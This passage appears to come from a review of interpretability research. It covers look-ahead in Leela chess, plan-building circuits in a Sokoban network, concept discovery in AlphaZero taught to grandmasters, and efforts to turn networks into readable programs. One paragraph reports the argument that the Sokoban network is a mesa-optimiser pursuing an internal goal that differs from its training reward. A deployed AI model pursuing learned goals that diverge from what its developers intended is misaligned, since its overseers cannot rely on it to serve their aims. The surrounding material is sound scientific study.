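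In other puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using filters like those in the original study. In 45.6% of them, the best line ended in checkmate, and about half of those checkmates took the solver only two moves.

One of the many layers might prefer the winning move by luck, so the researchers repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. A probe found the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and the same link in L12H12 again had an unusually large effect. They then cut this link in the forgotten puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still preferred the winning move. This pushed the winning move out of first place in 29.9% of them. Look-ahead therefore contributed to many of the correct answers that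 the network later dropped, though different links or simple heuristics may have been enough in the other cases.

The network's last layers seem to favour safe play. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. To measure the change across layers, Sandmann and colleagues took scores for properties such as king safety from an older version of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. For each layer, they calculated

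Δc = Σₘ π(m) × (c after move m − c before it)

where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and c is the score. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent. Later layers gave increasing weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then pushed the activations at the second-to-last layer in the direction that makes the policy put less weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129.

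Pushing the network in random directions helped much less than pushing it away from safety, so the safety preference is probably a real cause of the errors. But with the push away from safety, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the push must do more than recover answers the network had already found. Because puzzles tend to reward sacrifices and attacks, a network that played more boldly would solve more of them anyway.

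Leela's training objective doesn't seem to cause the forgetting. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move, so the network would have learned to output that move if such positions had come up in training. The full engine also finds the winning moves when given enough search, because the code outside the network can search past the sacrifice to positions that show it works. Knowing that a network contains a look-ahead mechanism is therefore not enough to predict its move.

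### Reading and changing plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have described look-ahead more fully in Sokoban than in chess. The Sokoban networks they studied use a design called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez and others introduced in 2019. These networks learn from rewards alone, with no search code and no built-in model of what each move does.

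The design suits planning. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers laid out like the board. The network runs through its layers three times before every move and keeps its activations for the next move, so it can continue working on a plan over many steps, which Leela's network can't do. Guez and others found that it solved 4.7% more levels when it received the first board ten times before acting.

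Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the network plans, which they define as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on them. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never". Each probe received only the 32 activations at the square in question, and it did far better than a probe given the board itself.

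The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form routes that usually connect boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw several routes grow at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In some levels, the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra passes, as expected if the network was improving its plan.

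They then tried to change the network's plan. They designed levels with a short and a long route, and rotated and reflected them to make 200 levels for the player's path and 200 for a box's path. On the short route, they added the probe's "never" vector to the activations. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads along it. Depending on the layer, the player took the long route in 90–99% of its levels, and the box did in 56–81%. Vectors from untrained probes succeeded in 28–34% of the player levels and 4–32% of the box levels, with large differences between attempts.

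These results show that the network represents a plan and acts on it. The evidence that it evaluates plans is less direct, because it comes mainly from watching routes change in selected levels. Bush and colleagues say the network's method resembles a parallel form of bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at the same time. Confirming this required finding the mechanism in the weights.

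### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did much of that work on another network with the same design. They found that individual channels contain the plan, so no probe is needed to read it. For example, a "box right" channel is high at each square from which the network plans to push a box right. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 as path channels, which hold planned moves for the boxes, the player or both. They couldn't interpret 21 of the others.

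To test this division, they erased what the channels remembered from the previous step while letting the network recompute them from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing the memory of a random 37 path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels. Editing the box channels also made the player take a different action 86.3% of the time.

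**Proposing a route.** The first weights to process the board detect boxes, targets and the player. They activate path channels on nearby squares, which creates short pieces of route leading away from each box and towards each target.

**Extending it.** The network then lengthens these pieces with convolutional kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. If the player pushes a box to the right from square (x, y), the box arrives at (x + 1, y), and from there the player might push it right again or down. In simplified form, the kernels do the following:

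right(x + 1, y) increases by a × right(x, y)

down(x + 1, y) increases by b × right(x, y)

Here a is larger than b, so a route continues straight unless something stops it. Other kernels extend routes backward from the targets. Since the kernels encode where a box goes after each push, Taufeeque and colleagues regard them as part of a learned model of the game.

On their own, the kernels would extend routes through walls and past targets. Signals from the board and from channels that mark targets stop this by adding negative values at those squares.

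The network can also revise a route, because the same kernels carry negative values. If a route runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the route and weakens it, so an alternative can take over. In one 20 × 20 level, a route growing backward from the target went straight through a junction, because straight extensions are stronger than turns. It later turned and hit a wall. The negative value spread back and weakened the activation at the junction, and the network then extended the route in the other direction, which led to the box.

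When the researchers changed the negative values at that wall to positive ones, the network planned a route straight through it. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at places where a plan had weakened suddenly next to a negative value. Making the value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold long-term plans, but only 48.9% for channels that hold short-term plans. They think negative values in short-term channels often have another cause, competition between routes.

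**Choosing between routes.** Short-term path channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

To carry out its plan, the network copies the box's route into the player's channels, shifted by one square because the player stands behind the box. Other channels then pick out the next move. After each move, the new board cancels the completed part of the plan. When two boxes must cross the same square, a long-term channel stores the later push and passes it to a short-term channel once the square is free.

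### Is this a known search method?

Taufeeque and colleagues list four things that any search algorithm needs. AlphaZero and the Sokoban network provide them in different ways:

| What a search needs | AlphaZero | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| A representation of states | Positions stored by the search code | Planned moves in the path channels |
| A model of what each move does | The rules of the game, applied by the code | Extension kernels and stopping signals |
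| A rule for what to explore next | The policy and the results so far | Extend every route at once, with straight moves favoured over turns |
| A way to value the results | Predicted outcomes, passed back along each line | The strength of a route's activations |

Bidirectional search is the textbook method closest to what the Sokoban network does, as Bush and colleagues suspected. A textbook program examines one state after another and can return to a state it has stored, whereas the network extends all its routes together on the same grids and backtracks by weakening a route until another replaces it.

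The network also doesn't compare routes by length. Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two partly built routes in its activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7, both two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two squares short, it chose the shorter one. The network normally finds short routes because they take fewer steps to connect, but the procedure doesn't guarantee the shortest.

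The account also led to a repair. The network was trained on 10 × 10 boards and failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15 because activations faded as a route grew longer. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain its hidden state by 1.2 let it solve these levels up to 25 × 25, though larger factors could make the plan chaotic. Four other networks, trained separately, developed similar path channels and extension kernels.

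Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. That goal can differ from the one used in training. Here, the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the path channels don't measure length. The argument depends on treating the strength of an activation as the value of a move. They say the two are similar but acknowledge several differences, including built-in biases towards some directions.

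For Sokoban, researchers have identified most of a search procedure and tested its main parts. This explains well how the network finds a route for one box, but a level has four boxes, and the player sometimes pushes one partway, moves another, and returns to the first. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch boxes. They also found that moving the player one square sometimes changed which plan the network chose, for no apparent reason.

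## Can people learn strategy from a superhuman game-playing network?

People may learn more from a chess network that plays better than any human than from the Sokoban network. Knowing how the Sokoban network finds a route probably wouldn't make anyone better at Sokoban. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so the way it evaluates positions didn't come from human games. Researchers have looked inside its network for concepts that chess players already use, and later for concepts that they don't.

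### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used functions that score a position for a known chess concept. Some checked simple facts, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others came from Stockfish and rated things like king safety or how freely the pieces can move. The researchers computed these scores for about 100,000 positions from human games and trained linear probes to predict them from AlphaZero's activations. They trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer, and repeated this for versions of the network saved during a million steps of training.

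For many concepts, the probes did poorly at every layer until about training step 32,000, then improved rapidly. Accuracy usually rose over the first ten of the network's 20 blocks of layers, then levelled off. The same probes did much worse on the raw board or on an untrained network, so AlphaZero must have learned to compute something related to these concepts.

McGrath and colleagues also tested how accurately known chess concepts predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. They fitted a formula to the network's value output using only the difference in the number of each type of piece. By training step 128,000, the formula's weights had settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. In a second formula, material and space had weights above zero by step 2,000, while mobility, king safety and threats became important only from about step 32,000.

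The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who co-wrote the study, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw the probe results. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the version from step 16,000, and he thought this was because it evaluated material better. He thought the next version, from step 64,000, mainly evaluated king safety better. This order, with material before king safety, matches the formulas.

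Probes can find only concepts that researchers thought to look for. McGrath and colleagues note that the second half of the network may be choosing a move or computing features that weren't on their list of concepts. They also broke the activations into recurring patterns without using any labels, but couldn't explain most of the patterns in later layers.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Their methods detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They call the deeper representations "alien". However, accuracy could also fall because the network discards information it no longer needs to choose a move, so the decline doesn't show that unfamiliar concepts have replaced human ones.

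### Finding concepts without naming them

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts by comparing good and bad plans. They began with positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the network, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. A concept that explains the difference was probably learned late in training, so it is less likely to be elementary.

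For each position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a line that it rated worse, and ignored pairs with similar ratings. They ran the network on every position along both lines. If z⁺ₜ is the activation vector after t moves of the better line and z⁻ₜ is the one for the worse line, the concept vector v is the solution to this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

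The constraints require the concept to be at least as strong in the better line as in the worse one at every step. As in a sparse autoencoder, minimising ‖v‖₁ sets most of v's entries to zero. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best. A vector of zeros would satisfy the constraints as written, so a working version must rule that out, for instance by requiring the better line to score at least 1 higher.

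Suppose there are only two activations and two steps, and the required gap is 1. The first activation is higher in the better line by 1 at both steps. The second is higher by 3 at the first step but lower by 2 at the next. The solution is v = (1, 0), which gives the second activation zero weight because it isn't consistently higher in the better line.

Many vectors can fit a single pair of lines, so Schut and colleagues added constraints from worse lines that branch off the preferred line at later moves. They could also reverse the inequality to find something the better plan avoids, such as losing a piece.

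To choose which layers to search, the researchers compared how many independent directions the network's activations span in AlphaZero's games and in grandmasters' games, using 17,184 positions. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The gap was similar in layer 23, which belongs to the part of the network that chooses moves, so they searched these two layers. The extra directions mean that AlphaZero's games produce more varied activations, but each one may not be a useful idea.

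### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position. To test whether a concept was useful elsewhere, Schut and colleagues looked for other positions where the same vector separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. They call these positions prototypes.

They then tried to teach the concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, choosing the latest one that agreed with the final network's top move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained this student to match the final network's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. After 50 passes through the small training set, the student did as well on the test positions as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

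The researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students learned less, even when tested on other random positions. The prototypes were therefore unusually good training material, but part of their benefit was not specific to one concept.

The novelty filter compares how well two sets of directions can reconstruct the concept vector. One set, h₁ to hₖ, comes from the network's activations on human games, and the other, a₁ to aₖ, from its activations on AlphaZero's games. The score is

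novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

where the coefficients β and γ are chosen to make each reconstruction as accurate as possible. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games give the better reconstruction. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original vectors passed both filters.

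With this definition, there is no need to ask experts whether an idea feels new, but it measures what appears in games instead of what players know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely get a chance to use it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a concept they count as novel may be closely related to familiar ones.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers turned the prototypes into puzzles, with AlphaZero's chosen move as the solution, and gave them to four grandmasters who were current or former world champions. The study had three phases:

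1. Each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. They studied the same puzzles alongside the lines that AlphaZero's search preferred.
3. They tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated or described the concept to them. Each player had different concepts, and the researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last phase. There are no scores for the second phase because the players could see the solutions.

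| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

All four improved, and their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. The fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before.

In one puzzle from the first phase, a grandmaster developed his bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The detour weakens the squares around Black's king, though it seems to waste a move. In AlphaZero's main line, White then gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better after this sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, but is losing otherwise.

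In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice near White's own king. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but said the pawn advance was "not natural". He solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it, and two of four afterwards.

### What did the grandmasters learn?

Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed to draw statistical conclusions. But they also report a significant average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is inconsistent with their own counts, in which scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Since each change is a whole number of puzzles and the average is 0.85, the standard error must be at least 0.32.

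The improvement might still be significant with the larger error, but that calculation treats the 13 concepts as independent, even though they came from only four people. A simpler check uses only the direction of each change. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. The results suggest a real improvement, but not conclusively.

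The larger problem is that the study had no comparison group. With only 12 to 16 puzzles in each phase, the final set could well have been somewhat easier by chance. The players also had practice, since by the last phase they had seen a dozen or more of AlphaZero's solutions, many of them counterintuitive. A player who learned only to distrust the most natural move would probably have solved more puzzles too.

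Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of priming may explain part of the improvement, but argue that top players are less likely to be primed than weaker players because they already search routinely for non-obvious ideas. This is plausible, but a control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have tested it directly. The researchers used a similar control for the machine student by training it on random positions.

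Even if the players improved because they studied the concepts, they may not have learned a procedure, and nobody extracted steps that another player could follow. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such labels oversimplify. They also say it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles for a concept have in common.

The players could instead have learned a pattern, such as a type of position in which provoking a pawn move works. Or they could have started to care less about losing material. Schut and colleagues speculate that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than people do. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could add puzzles where the natural move is best and puzzles for concepts the player hadn't studied. Learning a specific pattern should help mainly with the concept studied, while caring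 less about material would also affect the other puzzles and sometimes lead to mistakes.

Some of AlphaZero's preferences are arbitrary, so learning them won't necessarily improve a person's play. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, many experts consider two of Black's third moves equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times. Two of the resulting networks strongly preferred one move and two the other, with a probability of 86–93% on the preferred move. A student who copied one of these networks would learn a preference that another equally well-trained network doesn't have. Schut and colleagues reduce this risk by ignoring lines that the search rates as nearly equal, but they still score the grandmasters by agreement with AlphaZero.

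### Learning from games and engines

People had already learned from superhuman networks without access to their activations. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, became famous for the 37th move of their second game. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* recounts that the program had put the probability that a human would play that move at 1 in 10,000. After losing to a later version in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", a remark quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

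Watching such games may not have made players much better. *Computers and chess masters* summarises research by Choi and others, who found that the quality of moves in human Go games stayed fairly stable until a free engine based on deep learning came out in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years, with larger gains among younger players. Unlike a published game, an engine lets players analyse positions from their own games.

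The Go research also had a natural comparison group: players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new engines. Shin and others found that these players didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. Army service could have affected their play in other ways, but the comparison is still stronger evidence of learning than a before-and-after test of four people.

Some of that learning was probably imitation. When researchers ran 300 years of human games through an algorithm similar to AlphaGo's successor, its agreement with the human moves rose steeply after 2017. But players also seem to have developed ideas of their own. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Shin and others found a remarkable increase in new opening play between 2018 and 2021, along with better moves. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered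 problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026) still describes games as a rare example of machine-discovered strategies changing how people solve problems.

The book *Game Changer* analysed prominent themes in AlphaZero's chess games. Schut and colleagues argue that people who study games this way interpret them through concepts they already have, so they may overlook unfamiliar ones. Their method finds concept vectors in the network's activations and uses them to choose related positions. The grandmasters saw only these positions and the recommended moves, much as they would when using an engine. To find out whether the vectors helped, researchers would need to compare these puzzles with equally difficult ones chosen from AlphaZero's games without using its activations.

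Access to a network's internals has a clearer advantage when the network finds a better move than the one it plays, as in Leela's "forgotten" puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97% of these puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move it chose. A player who learned only from the network's moves would copy its cautious play and miss the sacrifices it had found.

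## Can a trained network be turned into a readable program?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles got better at finding its moves, but nobody gave them a procedure to follow. If researchers could convert a trained network into ordinary code, the code would be such a procedure, and people could read it, check it and run it without the network. Researchers have done this for small networks, each trained on one simple task. For language models, they have instead tried to make the weights easier to read.

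### MIPS: from a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole conversion with a method called MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). It works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a vector, the hidden state, as their memory. At step i, the network computes

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

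yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

where x is the input, h is the hidden state, y is the output, and f and g are small MLPs. A program that loops over a list and updates some variables has the same form, so MIPS only has to find readable versions of f and g. It does this in four steps:

1. It trains networks of different sizes and looks for the smallest one that gets every test example right.
2. It simplifies the weights. Many sets of weights compute the same function, because one can rotate or stretch the hidden state and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate. MIPS chooses a version in which the parts of the hidden state interact as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
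3. It collects the hidden states from the training data and looks for clusters. If the number of clusters is a power of two, they may represent combinations of bits. If they lie on a grid, each one may represent a list of integers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so MIPS relabels them 1, 2, 4 and 5. The network is now a finite-state machine, with a table that gives the next state for every state and input.
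4. It searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table and inserts them into a Python template.

When the network learned to add two binary numbers, its hidden states formed four clusters, which stood for two bits. MIPS turned them into these rules, where s and t are the next digits of the two numbers:

digit = carry XOR s XOR t

next carry = 1 if carry + s + t > 1, otherwise 0

This is the ripple-carry adder, a standard design in computer hardware. The programmer who read a binary adder's weights by hand had expected a method like this, but that network received all the digits at once and used a different method. A recurrent network receives the digits one pair at a time, so it makes sense for it to carry from one pair to the next. Michaud and colleagues also used a verification tool to prove that the Python program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

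Whether the code explains anything can depend on the simplification step. For a network that adds the last five numbers it has read, MIPS without this step produced a program that mixed five variables together at every update, using constants such as 198 and 483. With the step, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks on lists of bits or integers. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, solved 30 when asked to write a program from an example. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed, and failed 11 that GPT-4 Turbo solved.

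The test conditions favored GPT-4 Turbo in some ways and MIPS in others. GPT-4 had three attempts at each task, but it saw only two lists of ten items, while the networks trained on thousands of examples at a time. The researchers also dropped any task that their networks failed to learn. They say their benchmark can show that MIPS solves some tasks a language model misses, but not that MIPS is better than a language model. GPT-4 Turbo is now long out of date, so newer models may no longer miss those tasks.

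Michaud and colleagues identified two main reasons for failure. On some tasks, noise put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fitted it exactly. On others, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network used a continuous quantity instead of a fixed set of states. MIPS also failed on running totals modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, though it solved modulo 3. These are small problems, and the largest network needed for any of the 62 tasks had a hidden state of only 81 numbers. A language model has far more activations, and nobody has shown that they fall into a manageable number of clusters.

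### Networks that generate simple networks

MIPS cleans up a network after training. Three of its developers, Liao, Liu and Tegmark, had earlier tried to get simple weights from the start. *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks* (2023) describes their use of a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another. The hypernetwork applies the same computations throughout the network it generates, so it can produce regular patterns of weights more easily than irregular ones. Its training also penalised complexity by an adjustable amount.

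The researchers used it to produce networks that compute the L1 norm of 16 numbers (the sum of their absolute values). Each network had one hidden layer of 48 neurons and used a smooth version of ReLU. They expected to find one procedure but found three.

The **double-sided algorithm** is the one the researchers expected. It uses the identity |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which also appeared in the Pizza algorithm. It needs two neurons for each input, or 32 in total.

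**The pudding algorithm.** This uses a different identity:

|x₁| + … + |xₙ| = 2(ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(xₙ)) − (x₁ + … + xₙ)

For the numbers 3 and −2, this gives 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. The method needs one neuron for each input and one more for the plain sum, so 17 neurons would be enough for 16 inputs. A ReLU neuron can pass on the plain sum if a large constant keeps its input positive and the output layer subtracts that constant. A mirror-image version uses ReLU(−x) and adds the plain sum instead of subtracting it.

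**The convexity algorithm** connects the inputs to the hidden neurons with random weights and adds up the neurons' outputs. Each output rises in a random direction, so the sum forms a bowl that roughly resembles the L1 norm. This algorithm is the least accurate of the three, but it always appeared first in training, and some hypernetworks later switched to one of the others.

The pudding identity is simple algebra. Liao and colleagues don't claim that mathematicians had missed it, but they had thought the task needed more neurons. The networks almost always implemented the method imperfectly, and spread the plain sum over all the leftover neurons instead of using one.

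When the researchers trained the same network in the ordinary way, it was more accurate but so messy that they could only offer a hypothesis about how it worked. The networks generated by the hypernetwork were easier to understand, but explanations of them may not apply to ordinary networks, which may work differently. Some hypernetworks could also generate working networks for more than 16 inputs without retraining. This suggests they had learned a general method, but the study covers only this one task.

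### RASP and transformers built to become code

Transformers process tokens in parallel, so a Python loop describes them poorly. In 2021, Gail Weiss and others proposed a language called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A program starts with the list of tokens and the list of their positions. For each position, a "select" operation specifies which positions to read from, and "aggregate" combines the values there, as attention does. Other operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does.

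A RASP program shows one way a transformer could solve a task, but not that training would find it. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) reports that Weiss and others compared their programs with transformers trained on the same tasks and found varying degrees of similarity. For reversing a string, the attention patterns matched only partially.

In 2023, David Lindner and others released Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers can use the compiled transformers to test interpretability methods because they already know the algorithm each one implements. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) used Tracr to generate pairs of random programs and weights, then trained a model on them to translate weights back into code. However, compiled transformers differ from trained ones. They often have more layers than they need,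 as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out, and their weights follow a different distribution.

Also in 2023, Dan Friedman and others restricted a transformer during training so that people could always convert the result into a program, as *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes. Gradient descent still chooses the program, so the researchers don't have to write it. But attention has to pick out single positions, and variables have to take a limited set of values, so the method can't explain a transformer already trained without these restrictions.

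### Decompiling ordinary transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues removed this restriction in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026). They trained small GPT-2-style transformers by standard methods and then translated them into D-RASP, a version of RASP.

The translation gives each path that information can take through the network its own variable. It also replaces the network's internal dimensions with tokens and positions. For example, let E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, and let Q and K be the query and key matrices of a head in the first layer. Then the matrix

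A = EᵀQᵀKE

contains the part of the attention score that depends on the two tokens, for every pair of tokens. A person can read this matrix directly, because each row and column stands for a token. Similar matrices cover pairs of positions, and pairs of a token and a position. The translation is exact as long as a linear operation can replace the network's normalisation steps.

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so the exact program is usually far too long to read. The exact program for a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string had 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues therefore removed every part that made little difference to the output and, where possible, replaced the remaining matrices with named operations, such as "same token" or "previous position". The resulting three-line program averages all the tokens to get each character's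 share of the string, then uses those shares to score the possible answers.

The program for copying a string with no repeated tokens is only slightly longer. Each position first stores the token before it. To choose the next token, the program finds the position whose stored token matches the current one and outputs the token at that position. For example, when copying "D B K", after D it finds the position that stored D, which contains B, and outputs B. An induction head does the same thing, and the method found this algorithm automatically. The program applies to every string the model can take, whereas an attribution graph covers only one prompt.

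Huang and colleagues counted a program as successful if it gave the same output as the transformer, at every position that counted in training, on at least 90% of inputs. They trained the transformers on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested on lengths up to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, at least some of the transformers also worked at the longer lengths, and the method succeeded on all eight. The transformers handled the longer lengths for 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by rules, such as balanced brackets), and the method succeeded on nine of these. It failed on the transformers that couldn't handle longer inputs.

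We would expect this pattern if some transformers learn a general procedure and others rely on heuristics that stop working on longer strings. But a failure to decompile a transformer doesn't prove that it has no simple program. Decompiling also failed on five transformers that generalised well. In one of them, a linear operation couldn't replace the normalisation steps.

Even the successful programs can disagree with the transformer on up to one input in ten, and some contain a step that a person still has to interpret from examples. In the program for sorting numbers, for example, an attention step favours the smallest number larger than the current one. The next step has no name from the library, so the researchers had to inspect its inputs and outputs to see that it selects the largest entry.

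The largest of these models had only four layers, and each model learned a single task. They also represent positions in a way that most current language models don't. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program but might contain readable sub-programs for particular tasks, though they haven't tested this.

### Training with most weights set to zero

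A language model trained on varied text is closer to the systems people want to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make such a model readable by limiting its connections. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

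They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the model fixed at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where that output determines the closing mark. Together, the nodes have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections play no part in this task.

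Another circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far to estimate how deeply the current list is nested. A second head checks whether this average exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues used this account to predict two mistakes. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a simple list twice. A very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list only once. The full model made both mistakes. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, so this weakness wasn't peculiar to sparse training.

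Huang and colleagues decompiled a transformer for a language of brackets nested up to four deep. The resulting program also averages over the text, but it compares the share of opening brackets with the share of closing ones. Both shares shrink equally as the text grows, so length doesn't change which is larger. This program therefore needn't fail on long inputs, whereas the previous procedure should.

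Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because AI chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both ability and readability, but the researchers couldn't keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

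The evidence for readability also comes from favourable cases, three circuits chosen because they looked simple. The researchers interpreted each by hand in about a day, and they acknowledge that the circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found more encouraging evidence about the rest of the network. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an interpretable role on their own, far more than in an ordinary model.

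To learn about ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at every layer. They edited the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and translated the edit into the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single mark rose steeply, even though the string had opened with a double one. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. The results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but don't show that they process it the same way.

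### Splitting weights into simple parts

Parameter decomposition looks for simple parts in a trained model's weights, rather than in its activations as sparse autoencoders do. It does not change how the model is trained. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, researchers should look for them there.

The first version, from early 2025, was too expensive and too sensitive to its settings to be practical. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it cheaper, but still worked only with small models. The method reached a complete, though small, language model with Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, who call their version VPD. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

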